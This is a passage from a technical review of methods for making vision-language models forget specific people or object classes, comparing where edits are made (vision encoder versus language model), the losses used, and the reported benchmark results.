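| Both stages, no reward for "sorry" | 99.67 | 99.71 | 81.33 | 93.43 | 99.67 |
| Both stages, no retain reward | 99.33 | 80.57 | 93.33 | 85.43 | 0.67 |

In the gradient ascent row, Jia and colleagues trained the encoder and the language model together, so the result doesn't show the effect of editing the language model alone. The model stopped naming anybody, including the people it was supposed to keep naming, but still answered "yes" to almost every yes/no question, which looks like superficial forgetting.

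The yes/no test also uses only correct names, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 0% on forgetting and 100% on retention, close to the original model's scores. The original model confirmed the names of the three people in 98.67% of their pictures but could name them itself in only 77.67%. The name in the question may have helped it recognise them, or it may tend to agree. Asking whether a picture of Ferguson shows George Osborne would help separate these explanations.

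A bias toward answering "yes" cannot explain HFRU's own result, because the model output "yes" for the seven retained people and hardly ever for the three forgotten ones. Only the encoder had changed, so the forgotten people's pictures must now produce different features. The test also needed photographs of strangers, because if the model would still output "yes" for a stranger's photograph with Ferguson's name attached, its "no" for Ferguson's own photograph would distinguish Ferguson from a stranger.

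The ablations weaken the simple argument for editing the encoder. With stage two alone, training changed only the encoder, and the model stopped giving the names in 99.67% of cases, but it still answered "yes" to about half of the yes/no questions. Removing the penalty for the name had nearly the same effect. Editing the encoder can therefore leave the problem that Jia and colleagues attribute to editing the language model, and the training signal matters as much as the choice of which weights to edit.

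Jia and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from running the same stages on all the parameters, which sharply reduced forgetting on yes/no questions. They think the language model learned a shortcut, adjusting word probabilities instead of losing the concept. This seems plausible, though the experiment did not include training the language model alone.

### Wrong names and refusals

After stage one alone, the model confidently misnamed the forgotten people in 86.67% of cases, as that stage had trained it to do. The second stage corrects this only if it rewards refusals. Without the reward for "sorry", a wrong name and a refusal both score zero. After stage one, nearly all five answers in a group avoid the target's name, so they tie, every $A_j$ is zero, and training provides no signal to change them. When this reward was removed, the rate of wrong names was 99.67%.

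Jia and colleagues also prove that the extra reward must reduce false answers. At the optimum of this kind of training, an answer's probability is its probability under the reference model times $e^{R(y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the total is 1. With $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the extra reward multiplies the probability of every answer containing "sorry" by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, before rescaling. It doesn't change the other answers at that step, so they lose nearly all their probability when the total is rescaled to 1.

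The proof assumes that a false answer never contains the rewarded word. In the experiments, this assumption failed for a second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which tends to guess a name when it doesn't recognise a face. Under stage two alone, it learned to name somebody, retract the name, reconsider and apologise. In the example that Jia and colleagues print, it names the French politician Jean-Marc Ayrault before saying sorry. Such an answer contains a false name but still receives the reward. Wrong names made up 58.33% of this model's answers after stage two alone.

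To fix this, Jia and colleagues added explicit refusals to stage one and trained the whole model in that stage, including the language model. The rate of wrong names fell to 1%, and forgetting on yes/no questions reached 99.67%, higher than in the run that trained only the encoder. The two models differ in other ways too, but the result makes it unlikely that training the language model always impairs forgetting.

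Rewarding refusals has one legal advantage over the false names used in *Single Image Unlearning*, because a model that declines to answer does not attach inaccurate personal data to anyone. It also means that being "hallucination-free" is less of an achievement for faces than for dogs, where the model has to find a true but vaguer description.

### People on neither list

HFRU unlearned three people and raised retention on naming questions about seven others from 80.57% to 99.71%. Unlearning by itself should not make a model better at recognising the people it keeps. The improvement came from the second stage, which rewarded the model for producing the seven names. Without that reward, retention was the original 80.57%, although the first stage had still trained on examples of the seven. The training resembles teaching a classifier to handle ten known people, three of whom it must refuse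 to name.

The retention score therefore provides little evidence about whether the model can still recognise everyone else it could before. The average on four general benchmarks rose slightly, from 59.92 to 60.47, but these test skills such as reading text in images and answering college-level questions. They would not show whether the model could no longer recognise another football manager besides Ferguson. Jia and colleagues also report no error bars, because repeating the reinforcement learning would have taken too much compute.

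Their test on objects gives better evidence of generalisation, at least for forgetting. The model was trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons to forget dogs and elephants and keep giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. When it described sketches, a style absent from training, forgetting was 99.47% and retention 95.12%. An edit that had only memorised the training pictures would not have worked so well on sketches. But training had again rewarded the model for keeping the retained categories, and the test included no cats or wolves, so it doesn't show what happened to the animals most like dogs.

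### Pictures rebuilt from hidden states

Jia and colleagues also tried to make the surviving information visible. They gave the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B a photograph without a question, took the hidden states (internal vectors) from its last layer, and trained a small network to translate these into CLIP features. An image generator then drew a picture from these features using IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets it work from a reference image. HFRU changed the rebuilt pictures of forgotten concepts, while most competing methods left them looking much the same.

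These pictures are some evidence that the concept was removed, but weaker evidence than they seem. The hidden states come from the end of the language model, not from the encoder that HFRU edits. The translating network was also trained on the original model, so if an edit only rearranged the hidden states, the old network could fail on them while a new one succeeded. Training a new network on the edited model would be a fairer test, like the retraining tests that check whether a concept is gone or only hidden.

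HFRU is also an output-level method, unlike contrastive visual forgetting, which applies a loss to the features themselves. HFRU's rewards don't train the encoder to discard information that is absent from the model's text output.

### Choosing weights by their gradients

MMUNLEARNER, the method of Huo and colleagues, can change weights anywhere in the model but uses gradients to select them. It computes how sensitive each weight is to two sets of questions. The target set $T$ contains questions about pictures of the people to forget. The preserved set $P$ contains text-only questions about those same people, along with questions about everyone else. A weight $\theta_i$ takes part in the forgetting only if

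$$\frac{(\partial \mathcal{L}_T / \partial \theta_i)^2}{(\partial \mathcal{L}_P / \partial \theta_i)^2} \geq 1,$$

with both gradients computed on the model before unlearning. The resulting list of ones and zeros is called a saliency mask. If a weight's squared gradient is 0.04 for Marrow's photographs and 0.01 for the material to keep, gradient ascent may change it. If the two values are the other way round, gradient ascent leaves it alone. Since the written facts about Marrow belong to $P$, the mask tries to spare the weights on which they depend.

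Huo and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with MLLMU-Bench, a set of invented people with portraits and biographies. The model had to learn about these people before it could forget them. With the mask, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people's pictures fell from 45.8% to 31.2%, while plain gradient ascent lowered it only to 43.2%. Accuracy on text-only questions about them fell from 38.4% to 34.2% with the mask and to 32.5% with gradient ascent. The mask therefore helps to remove visual knowledge while keeping more of the textual knowledge, although the model's accuracy on these questions was low even before unlearning.

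They also ran the method on different parts of the model, the comparison HFRU lacks. The last column gives accuracy on the benchmark's picture questions about real people, whom the model should still recognise.

| Weights that could change | Pictures of forgotten people | Text-only questions about them | Pictures of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 38.4% | 47.4% |
| Language model and projector | 30.4% | 33.4% | 46.5% |
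| Vision encoder | 33.6% | 33.0% | 38.3% |
| All | 31.2% | 34.2% | 46.7% |

On these figures, editing only the encoder made the model forget slightly less and did much more damage to its recognition of real people. Huo and colleagues attribute the damage to the mask, because they computed the encoder's mask with no real people in set $P$.

In the table, accuracy on text-only questions fell from 38.4% to 33.0% when only the encoder could change. These questions bypass the encoder, so their scores should not have changed. Either scores vary by several points between runs or something else differed. The three-point advantage in forgetting from changing the language model is therefore very weak evidence. The nine-point loss on real people is larger than the 5.4-point drop on text-only questions, so it is somewhat stronger evidence.

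### Changing a single layer

Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, change one layer in a single step. Their method, SLUG, gives each layer $l$ two scores:

$$\text{importance}(l) = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_f\|}{\|\theta_l\|}, \qquad \text{alignment}(l) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_f,\; \nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_r\big)$$

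High importance means that the forgetting gradient is large compared with the layer's own weights, which Cai and colleagues take as a sign that the layer matters for the target. Low alignment means that the forgetting and retaining gradients point in largely unrelated directions, so a step along the forgetting gradient should have little effect on what the model is meant to retain. SLUG shortlists the layers that no other layer beats on both scores. It then moves the weights of one of these layers along its forgetting gradient, searching for a step size that removes the target with little other harm. For CLIP, the forgetting step pushes the features of the target's pictures away from those of its captions.

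The choice of layer matters a good deal. In tests on CLIP alone, the model recognised 61.4% of celebrity pictures before any change and 58.3% after SLUG removed a person. The figure was 52.9% when Cai and colleagues picked a layer at random and 53.7% when they updated every layer.

In LLaVA-1.5, SLUG edits the vision encoder. Cai and colleagues used it to remove ten celebrities one at a time, and the model's accuracy at naming them fell from 99.5% to an average of 2.8%. The edits also lowered the average score on a benchmark of general visual perception from 1,481 to 1,296. Each forget set contained between 1,000 and 6,000 captioned pictures of the person. That many pictures of Elon Musk are easy to find, but it would be hard to find as many of most people with a good privacy claim.

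Cai and colleagues tested SLUG on LLaVA only with a naming question, and they write that they cannot claim to have completely erased anyone. When Jia and colleagues tried SLUG on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with their ten faces, it scored 95.67% for forgetting on naming questions but only 12.33% on yes/no questions. The model's average score on general benchmarks fell from 59.92 to 26.28. Jia and colleagues cite SLUG as a method that fine-tunes the language model, but Cai and colleagues edited the encoder when they used it on LLaVA. If Jia and colleagues also edited the encoder, their result is another case in which changing the encoder stopped the model from naming people but not from confirming their names.

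### Evidence for the language model

*Where Identity Lives* locates the knowledge in the language model. It studies LLaVA-1.5-7B after fine-tuning on MLLMU-Bench's invented people, using questions such as where the person in the picture lives. Its first test, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Show the model the right portrait and record its internal activations.
2. Swap in another person's portrait, so that the right answer becomes less likely.
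3. Copy the original activations of one component back in and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

Feed-forward layers 7 to 12 of the language model's 32 (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) restored the most at the positions of the visual tokens. When a written name replaced the portrait, layers 0 to 5 restored the most.

A component may pass information along without storing it, so the second test copied fine-tuned weights into a model that had never learned about these people. Copying only the feed-forward weights produced about 80% of the gain from copying both feed-forward and attention weights. Copying only the attention weights produced 58%.

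The third test compared the weights that matter for personal facts with those that matter for visible details such as hair colour. The two sets overlapped most in the encoder and projector, and least in the language model's feed-forward layers. By this measure, the encoder is the riskiest place to edit, because the same weights are also used for ordinary vision. This is consistent with the damage Huo and colleagues found, but not with HFRU's steady scores on general benchmarks.

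The paper's unlearning method trains only a selected quarter of the feed-forward layers, with a second loss to preserve answers about clothing and background. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correct answers about the forgotten people fell from 84% to 36%, and those about other people from 83.4% to 74.9%. Without the second loss, training the selected layers resulted in 50% and 76.8%. Training the same number of randomly chosen layers resulted in 0.7% for both groups, which means the model had broken down.

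This is good evidence about where a model stores the facts it can retrieve from a face, but weaker evidence about where it recognises the face. A picture of a face doesn't show the person's home city, so it is not very surprising that this fact is stored in the language model. The transplant covered only parts of the language model, so it could not have revealed any role for the encoder. The people were also invented, and the model learned each of them from one tidy profile, whereas CLIP may have been trained on thousands of captioned pictures of a celebrity. These results and most of HFRU's would fit a model in which the encoder distinguishes faces and the language model attaches facts to them.

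One difficulty with editing the language model is that the same knowledge can be reached through text or images. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) argues that selecting neurons one at a time makes a model forget unevenly across the two, because it ignores how information flows from layer to layer. Its method edits whole paths of neurons instead.

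Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, found the same unevenness in two models tested on memes. After text-only unlearning, the language model did worse on the target when given only text, but often recovered when also given the image. Their method still edits only the language model, but prepares it first. They simulate a few steps of text-only unlearning, reconnect the language model to the frozen encoder and projector, and measure forgetting and retention with images. They then adjust the starting weights so that the same steps would give a better result.

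On one set of memes with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reduced accuracy on the forgotten memes to 20.8% when the model was given the images, and kept accuracy on the retained memes at 72.3%. Ordinary gradient ascent with a retain loss reduced accuracy on the forgotten memes to 0.9%, but left it at only 31.2% on the retained ones. The targets were clusters of similar memes, so the method may work differently on faces. Even after this preparation, accuracy on the forgotten memes was about twice as high with images as with text alone (9.8%). Anyone who removes Marrow by editing the language model therefore has to test the result with her photograph, even if the model can no longer answer any written question about her.

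## How the target's internal features are moved

Different losses can guide an edit to the vision encoder. HFRU and AUVIC both use a loss on the model's text output. Other methods apply the loss to the features themselves, so that training can move the target's features to a chosen place and keep everyone else's where they were.

### A signal from words and a signal from features

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, argue that a loss on the final words suits training that changes the whole model. If only the visual module (the vision encoder and the projector) can change, the signal has to travel back through the frozen language model, and they expect it to be much weaker when it arrives. The chain rule shows where the language model comes in. Let $v$ be the visual tokens that the projector produces and $\theta$ the weights of the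 visual module. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_v \mathcal{L}.$$

The factor $\partial v/\partial\theta$ describes how the weights affect the visual tokens, and it is the same for any loss. The factor $\nabla_v \mathcal{L}$ describes how the loss changes with the tokens. For a loss on words, computing this factor requires backpropagating through every layer of the language model. LLaVA-1.5 turns a photograph into 576 visual tokens of 4,096 numbers each, about 2.4 million numbers, and the loss depends on them only through the probabilities of a few words. Many different sets of tokens would produce the same words. For a loss on features, such as $\|v - v^*\|^2$, where $v^*$ is the chosen destination, the factor is $2(v - v^*)$, which gives each number its own direction.

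*BASIC* (2025) and *DV-SFT* (2026) criticize ordinary multimodal training for optimizing the correctness of the text without directly supervising the visual tokens. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding a loss on intermediate visual features preserves fine detail better.

The better argument for a feature loss, though, is that a loss on words contains little information about where the features should go. Its signal does not seem to be weak. *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, a follow-up paper by Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), tried older methods on the visual module alone, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and MLLMU-Bench, which includes invented people. Gradient ascent on the whole model left accuracy on picture questions at 43.2% for the forgotten people, 45.0% for the retained people and 47.0% for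 real celebrities. With the language model frozen, the same method reduced these to 21.6%, 22.8% and 21.2%, all below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The signal clearly reached the encoder strongly enough to ruin it. Uniform weakening might not matter much anyway, because Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each gradient by its typical recent size.

### The original encoder as teacher

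Wang, Niu and colleagues' 2025 method, visual knowledge distillation, uses a feature loss only for what the model should keep. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce what another model, the teacher, computes. Here the teacher is the original visual module and the student is the copy that training edits. For pictures in the retain set, let $t_r$ be the teacher's features at the projector's output and $f_r$ the student's. The total loss is

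$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \beta\,\|f_r - t_r\|^2.$$

The method still causes forgetting through a loss on the model's text output, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}$, which combines gradient ascent on questions about the target's pictures with ordinary training on text-only questions about the target and on all questions about other people. It also protects weights with a saliency mask like MMUNLEARNER's. Before training, it removes neurons that are much more active for the target's pictures than for the material to keep.

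Wang, Niu and colleagues tested the parts separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B with MLLMU-Bench. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | Pictures of forgotten people | Pictures of retained people | Pictures of real people | Text-only questions about forgotten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 45.2 | 47.4 | 38.4 |
| Output loss, whole model | 40.0 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 33.6 |
| Output loss, visual module only | 15.8 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 24.0 |
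| The same with the mask | 33.2 | 39.1 | 40.5 | 33.4 |
| The same with distillation | 30.8 | 40.7 | 44.8 | 30.6 |
| The same with both | 29.8 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 35.8 |

Distillation repaired most of the damage, and it worked better than the mask on real people, who were not in the retain set. As the distillation strength $\beta$ rose, accuracy on real people first improved and then fell, and 0.3 was the best compromise. Presumably, when the teacher covers only the retain set, a high $\beta$ constrains the model so strongly on those images that training changes how it handles others.

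The text-only score in the last column should have stayed at exactly 38.4% because the language model was frozen, but it changed, as it did in Huo and colleagues' encoder-only run. In the same test, the follow-up paper reports the expected 38.4% for its complete method and for three older methods confined to the visual module.

### Push, pull and hold still

Contrastive visual forgetting, the method in the 2026 paper, also applies a feature loss to the target. It trains low-rank adapters in the visual module and keeps the language model frozen. The reference is the original model, which needs no extra memory because switching off the adapters restores it.

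The first step pushes the target's features away from their old position. For a picture of Tilda Marrow, let $z^u$ be the average of the visual tokens in the edited model and $z^r$ the average in the original model, both scaled to length 1. A queue $Q$ holds features that the original model produced for pictures at earlier training steps. The push loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{k\in Q} e^{\,z^u\cdot k/\tau}}{e^{\,z^u\cdot z^r/\tau} + \sum_{k\in Q} e^{\,z^u\cdot k/\tau}},$$

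where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to similarity. Ordinary contrastive learning puts the matching pair in the numerator, to bring the two together. This loss puts everything else there, so it falls as Marrow's new features become less similar to her old ones than to the queue.

Suppose that $\tau = 0.1$ and that the queue has ten entries, each with a cosine of 0.5 to Marrow's features. At the start $z^u$ equals $z^r$, and the loss is 2.76. If training turns her features until their cosine with the old position is 0.2, and the other cosines stay at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.005 and can barely fall further. If the loss instead rewarded the squared distance between the two averages, without scaling them to length 1, training would keep moving the averages apart for as long as it ran.

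Wang, Niu and colleagues do not specify whose pictures are in the queue. If it includes other photographs of Marrow, the loss also pulls her new features back towards their old neighbourhood, which counteracts the push.

The second step gives the features a destination. It computes an anchor $p$, the mean of the original model's features for the retained pictures in the current training batch, and pulls the target towards it:

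$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}} = 1 - \cos(z^u, p).$$

The third step holds retained pictures still, much as visual knowledge distillation does. If $H^u$ and $H^r$ contain all the visual tokens of a retained picture in the edited and original models, and $N$ is the number of tokens, the loss is their mean squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hold}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\|H^u - H^r\|_F^2.$$

An ordinary loss on the correct answers for the retain set, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$, completes the objective:

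$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,(\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}}) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hold}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}.$$

The method keeps each token of the retained pictures in place, but it pushes and pulls only the average of the target's tokens. An edit could therefore satisfy both losses by adding the same vector to all 576 of Marrow's tokens, which would leave the differences between them intact. The language model receives the individual tokens, so some of the information that identified her might survive.

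### Why the push needs a destination

Adding the components one at a time on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MLLMU-Bench gave these percentages of correct answers to picture questions:

| Training | Forgotten people | Retained people | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| Push | 26.4 | 31.5 | 40.6 |
| Push and pull | 28.3 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| … and hold still | 29.6 | 40.7 | 42.8 |
| … and train on answers | 32.2 | 43.2 | 45.6 |
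| … and restrict updates to the null space | 29.6 | 45.0 | 47.0 |

Pushing alone lowered the score on the retained people by 13.7 points. Adding the pull recovered more than half of that but reduced forgetting by two points. The feature space has thousands of dimensions, so Marrow's features can move away from their old position in countless directions, and the push loss does not penalize the directions that damage features the model needs for everyone else. The encoder also uses the same weights for every picture, so moving the target's features further usually changes other people's features more.

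The mean is a good destination partly because it is close. If any two people's feature vectors have a cosine of 0.5, the mean of many of them has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ with each person, or an angle of 45 degrees. Any other individual is 60 degrees away, and a random direction is around 90. The mean also captures what pictures of people have in common, so the language model should treat Marrow as some unspecified person. In practice, the training used a batch size of four, so the mean covered only a handful of pictures and changed at every step.

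Wang, Niu and colleagues also report that the contrastive push beats the simple squared-distance push, which left accuracy on forgotten people at 40.0%. This comparison is probably invalid. All six scores for the squared-distance push are identical to those they give elsewhere for gradient ascent with a retain loss on the whole model. The six include lower text-only scores, which a frozen language model could not have produced. Someone seems to have copied the wrong row. The table also has no result for the complete method without the pull, so it does not show how much the pull contributes once the other protections are in place.

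*AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for a fixed destination. Its method finds a single perturbation that makes the original model reply that it can't identify the people in the forget set. The search favours small perturbations that shift all the pictures' features in the same direction. The features of the perturbed pictures are the destination, and training changes the encoder until the unperturbed pictures produce them too.

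On MLLMU-Bench, with a tenth of the people marked for forgetting, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 38.6% on retained people and 52.3% on celebrities. With AIM, the scores were 38.5% and 51.7%. Without the penalty on size, the destination was much further away and the scores fell to 28.3% and 21.4%. When Lee and colleagues skipped the fixed destination and trained the encoder on all the same losses at once, the scores were 29.9% and 19.3%. Using a random vector as the destination didn't harm the model, but it didn't make it forget either, and accuracy on the people to be forgotten rose slightly from 43.2% to 44.0%. Lee and colleagues explain that the pictures then have to move in unrelated directions, so their gradients cancel out.

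AIM itself caused rather little forgetting on this test, where the score fell from 43.2% to 39.2%. It had a larger effect on ReMem, a benchmark that checks answers for exact keywords. Correct answers about forgotten people fell from 91.7% to 38.3%, and those about retained people fell from 100% to 78.8%. Lee and colleagues therefore have good evidence that distant or vague destinations cause harm, but not that a nearby one is enough to make the model forget thoroughly.

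### Updates in rarely used directions

The last row of the ablation table adds a null-space constraint on the weights, which confines the edit to directions that retained pictures do not use. The constraint is meant to avoid conflicts between the gradients for forgotten and retained people. Lee and colleagues found such conflicts when no protection was used, with an average cosine of about −0.12 and lower values in the encoder's late layers.

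Wang, Niu and colleagues apply it in each layer of the visual module. They pass the retained pictures through the original model, collect the vector $x$ that enters the layer for each token, and average the products to get a covariance matrix:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

The larger an eigenvalue of $C$, the larger the component that retained pictures typically have along its eigenvector. A low-rank adapter adds $BAx$ to the layer's output. The method fills the rows of $A$ with the $r$ eigenvectors that have the smallest eigenvalues, freezes $A$, and trains only $B$. If $x$ has no component in these directions, then $Ax = 0$ and the adapter leaves the layer's output unchanged for any $B$.

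Two dimensions are enough to see this. Suppose the retain set contains two glacier presenters with vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and Marrow's vector is (0.7, 0.71). The covariance matrix of the two presenters is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the rarely used direction is the second axis and $A = (0\;\;1)$. For Marrow, $Ax$ is 0.71, and for the presenters it is 0.1 and −0.1. For simplicity, let the original layer pass its input through unchanged, and suppose training arrives at $B = (0, -1)^{\top}$. Marrow's output becomes (0.7, 0), which points exactly towards the mean of the presenters. She has moved by 0.71 and they have moved by only 0.1 each. If $A$ had pointed along Marrow's own features instead, as it roughly would after an unconstrained step, the same move for her would have shifted the presenters by 0.55 and 0.45.

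In the example, the edit also makes the two presenters indistinguishable. Both outputs are now (1, 0), because the edit removed the second coordinate, which was small but was the only difference between them. A direction in which retained pictures usually have small components can still distinguish two similar people. A low average movement on the retain set therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still recognises everyone in it.

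The name "null space" is also only approximate. In a true null space the eigenvalues would be exactly zero, but a few thousand pictures with hundreds of tokens each will leave hardly any direction in a 1,024-dimensional layer completely unused. The method takes the $r$ smallest eigenvalues whatever their size, so Wang, Niu and colleagues write $Ax \approx 0$. Small errors in one layer also change the next layer's input.

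The edit also cannot move the target if the target rarely uses these directions either. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied this in image classifiers in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*. They fitted a small set of directions to the retained classes and measured how well these could reconstruct each picture's features just before the final layer. In the original classifier, the errors were very similar for the classes to forget and the classes to keep. They differed clearly only in a classifier retrained without the forgotten classes. This suggests that, before unlearning, the target uses the leftover directions little more than other classes do. Faces in CLIP may behave differently, and the constraint applies to every layer rather than only the last, but the result is a reason to expect limited room for separation.

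The measured benefit is modest. Adding the constraint raised accuracy on retained people from 43.2% to 45.0% and on real people from 45.6% to 47.0%, while lowering accuracy on forgotten people from 32.2% to 29.6%. Fixing $A$ to random directions gave accuracies of 43.6%, 44.8% and 32.4%, respectively, about the same as no constraint, so the choice of directions seems to matter. But the forget set contains only 25 people, so a difference of two or three points represents only a few questions.

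AIM uses a softer version of the same idea. It divides each weight's update by a score for how strongly that weight affects the features of retained people, so important weights change slowly but no direction is completely blocked. The developer computes the scores for everyone after the original fine-tuning and later subtracts the contribution of anyone who asks to be removed. Unlike contrastive visual forgetting, AIM therefore doesn't need retained pictures at deletion time, but this works only if the developer saved the scores.

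### How much the feature losses gained

The full version of contrastive visual forgetting did better than MMUNLEARNER, the strongest earlier method in Wang, Niu and colleagues' comparison, as measured by the percentage of picture questions LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly. UMU-Bench and CLEAR mainly cover invented people whom the model learns about before unlearning.

| Benchmark | Method | Forgotten people | Retained people | Real-world test |
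|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLMU-Bench | None | 45.8 | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| | MMUNLEARNER | 31.2 | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| | Contrastive visual forgetting | 29.6 | 45.0 | 47.0 |
| CLEAR | None | 63.3 | 54.0 | 53.7 |
| | MMUNLEARNER | 36.2 | 46.6 | 52.3 |
| | Contrastive visual forgetting | 32.4 | 50.0 | 53.0 |
| UMU-Bench | None | 76.0 | 76.3 | 44.8 |
| | MMUNLEARNER | 46.0 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| | Contrastive visual forgetting | 44.2 | 74.4 | 43.2 |

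The 20-point advantage on UMU-Bench's retained people is the most impressive result, but training kept those same people's features from changing, so the real-world column is a fairer test of the method's effect on everyone else. The real-world score fell only slightly with LLaVA. With Qwen2-VL-7B on UMU-Bench, it fell from 48.0% to 36.1%, and the score for retained people fell from 71.8% to 63.3%.

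Wang, Niu and colleagues did not include their earlier method, visual knowledge distillation, among the baselines. On MLLMU-Bench with LLaVA, the earlier method scored 29.8% on forgotten people and 45.0% on retained people, while the newer one scored 29.6% and 45.0%. With Qwen2-VL-7B, the two papers report identical scores for all three kinds of picture (42.8%, 56.0% and 75.4%). On CLEAR, the newer method is one to two points better at forgetting. Most of the improvement over older methods therefore seems to come from keeping retained features fixed. Moving the target's features directly, instead of through a loss on words, seems to add little.

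The time savings are clearer. An epoch of contrastive visual forgetting took about 22 minutes, compared with nearly an hour for methods that train the whole model.

### Writing an image as a sum of concepts

Moving features toward the mean of retained features sends every photograph in a batch to the same point, regardless of what else is in the picture, such as the parka or the ice. *ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead moves each picture's features toward their original values with the target's share removed. It works on CLIP alone, without a language model attached, and removes classes of object rather than people.

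ICED first builds a vocabulary by having ChatGPT describe the pictures in the forget set, keeping the common, non-redundant concepts, and adding some general background terms. About 500 concepts were enough. CLIP's text encoder turns each concept into a vector. Because CLIP's image and text vectors lie in different regions of the space, ICED subtracts the average image vector $\mu$ from each image vector and the average concept vector from each concept vector, then rescales them all to length 1.

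It then writes each centred image vector $z$ as a weighted sum of the concept vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $C$:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \geq 0}\; \|Cw - z\|^2 + \lambda\,\|w\|_1.$$

The weights cannot be negative, so concepts can be added but not subtracted. The penalty on the sum of the weights makes most of them zero. With a single concept whose cosine with the picture is $\rho$, the best weight is $\rho - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Lin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.35, so a lone concept needs a cosine above 0.175 to get a nonzero weight. A photograph of an airliner might be represented as 0.5 "airplane", 0.3 "sky" and 0.2 "runway".

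Three losses then train the image encoder $f$. Let $\hat z$ be the picture rebuilt from its concepts, and $\tilde z$ the picture rebuilt after setting the weights of "airplane" and its synonyms to zero, in both cases with $\mu$ added back and the length rescaled to 1. For pictures in the forget set,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \cos\big(\hat z,\; f(x) - \hat z\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}} = \|f(x) - \tilde z\|^2.$$

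For the retain set, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}$ is CLIP's usual loss for matching pictures with their captions.

Lin and colleagues describe $\hat z$ in the forgetting loss as the embedding of the target concept, but their formula uses all the weights, including those for sky and runway. If $f(x)$ also has length 1 and makes an angle $\theta$ with $\hat z$, the forgetting loss equals $-\sin(\theta/2)$. Minimising it pushes the features away from the whole image, just as an undirected push would, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}}$ has to determine where they end up.

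The results fit this reading. Lin and colleagues removed "airplane" from a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder and tested it by zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the class name that best matches the picture. The forgetting loss alone reduced accuracy on airplanes from 54.1% to 0%, but it also cut accuracy on the other nine classes from 66.6% to 40.5% and on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, from 53.8% to 41.8%. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}}$ raised these to 55.9% and 49.6%. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}$ instead raised accuracy on the nine retained classes, on which it trains, to 70.9% but left ImageNet at 41.8%. The destination set by $\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}}$ therefore preserved concepts outside the retain set better than training on the retain set did. Lin and colleagues did not test $\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}}$ without the forgetting loss, which would show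 whether that loss is needed when the destination already leaves the airplane out.

With all three losses, ICED removed the target almost completely at little cost elsewhere:

| CLIP image encoder | Concept removed | Target | Retained classes | A different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Airplane | 54.1% → 1.2% | 66.6% → 74.6% | ImageNet: 53.8% → 52.0% |
| ResNet-101 | Airplane | 70.6% → 0% | 75.4% → 82.8% | ImageNet: 55.3% → 53.1% |
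| ResNet-50 | Box turtle | 68.0% → 1.2% | 48.7% → 50.7% | CIFAR-10: 68.8% → 65.1% |
| ResNet-101 | Box turtle | 80.0% → 2.0% | 54.7% → 53.7% | CIFAR-10: 73.8% → 70.0% |

The retained classes for the box turtle are its three closest relatives in the dataset, which makes the test fairly demanding, although ICED trained on those classes directly. Training on the retained classes probably also explains why removing airplanes improved the model's recognition of the other nine classes. CLIP-LIP, the most competitive rival, edits the text side of CLIP. After its edit, accuracy on box turtles was still 37% with ResNet-50, but it was 2% with ResNet-101, the same as ICED's.

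### What the selectivity theorem covers

Lin and colleagues also prove that removing a concept's share affects the target much more than anything else. Write the centred image vector as

$$h = C_T w_T + C_R w_R + r,$$

where $C_T$ contains the target's concept vectors, $C_R$ contains all the others, and $r$ is whatever the concepts fail to capture. The edited vector is $\tilde h = C_R w_R + r$. CLIP scores a picture against a text query by a dot product. Let $p_T$ be a query about the target and $p_R$ a query about something else, both of length 1. Suppose that $p_T$ has a dot product of at least $\alpha$ with every target concept, and that $p_R$ has one of at most $\eta$ in size. Then

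$$p_T\cdot h - p_T\cdot\tilde h \;\geq\; \alpha\,\|w_T\|_1, \qquad |p_R\cdot h - p_R\cdot\tilde h| \;\leq\; \eta\,\|w_T\|_1.$$

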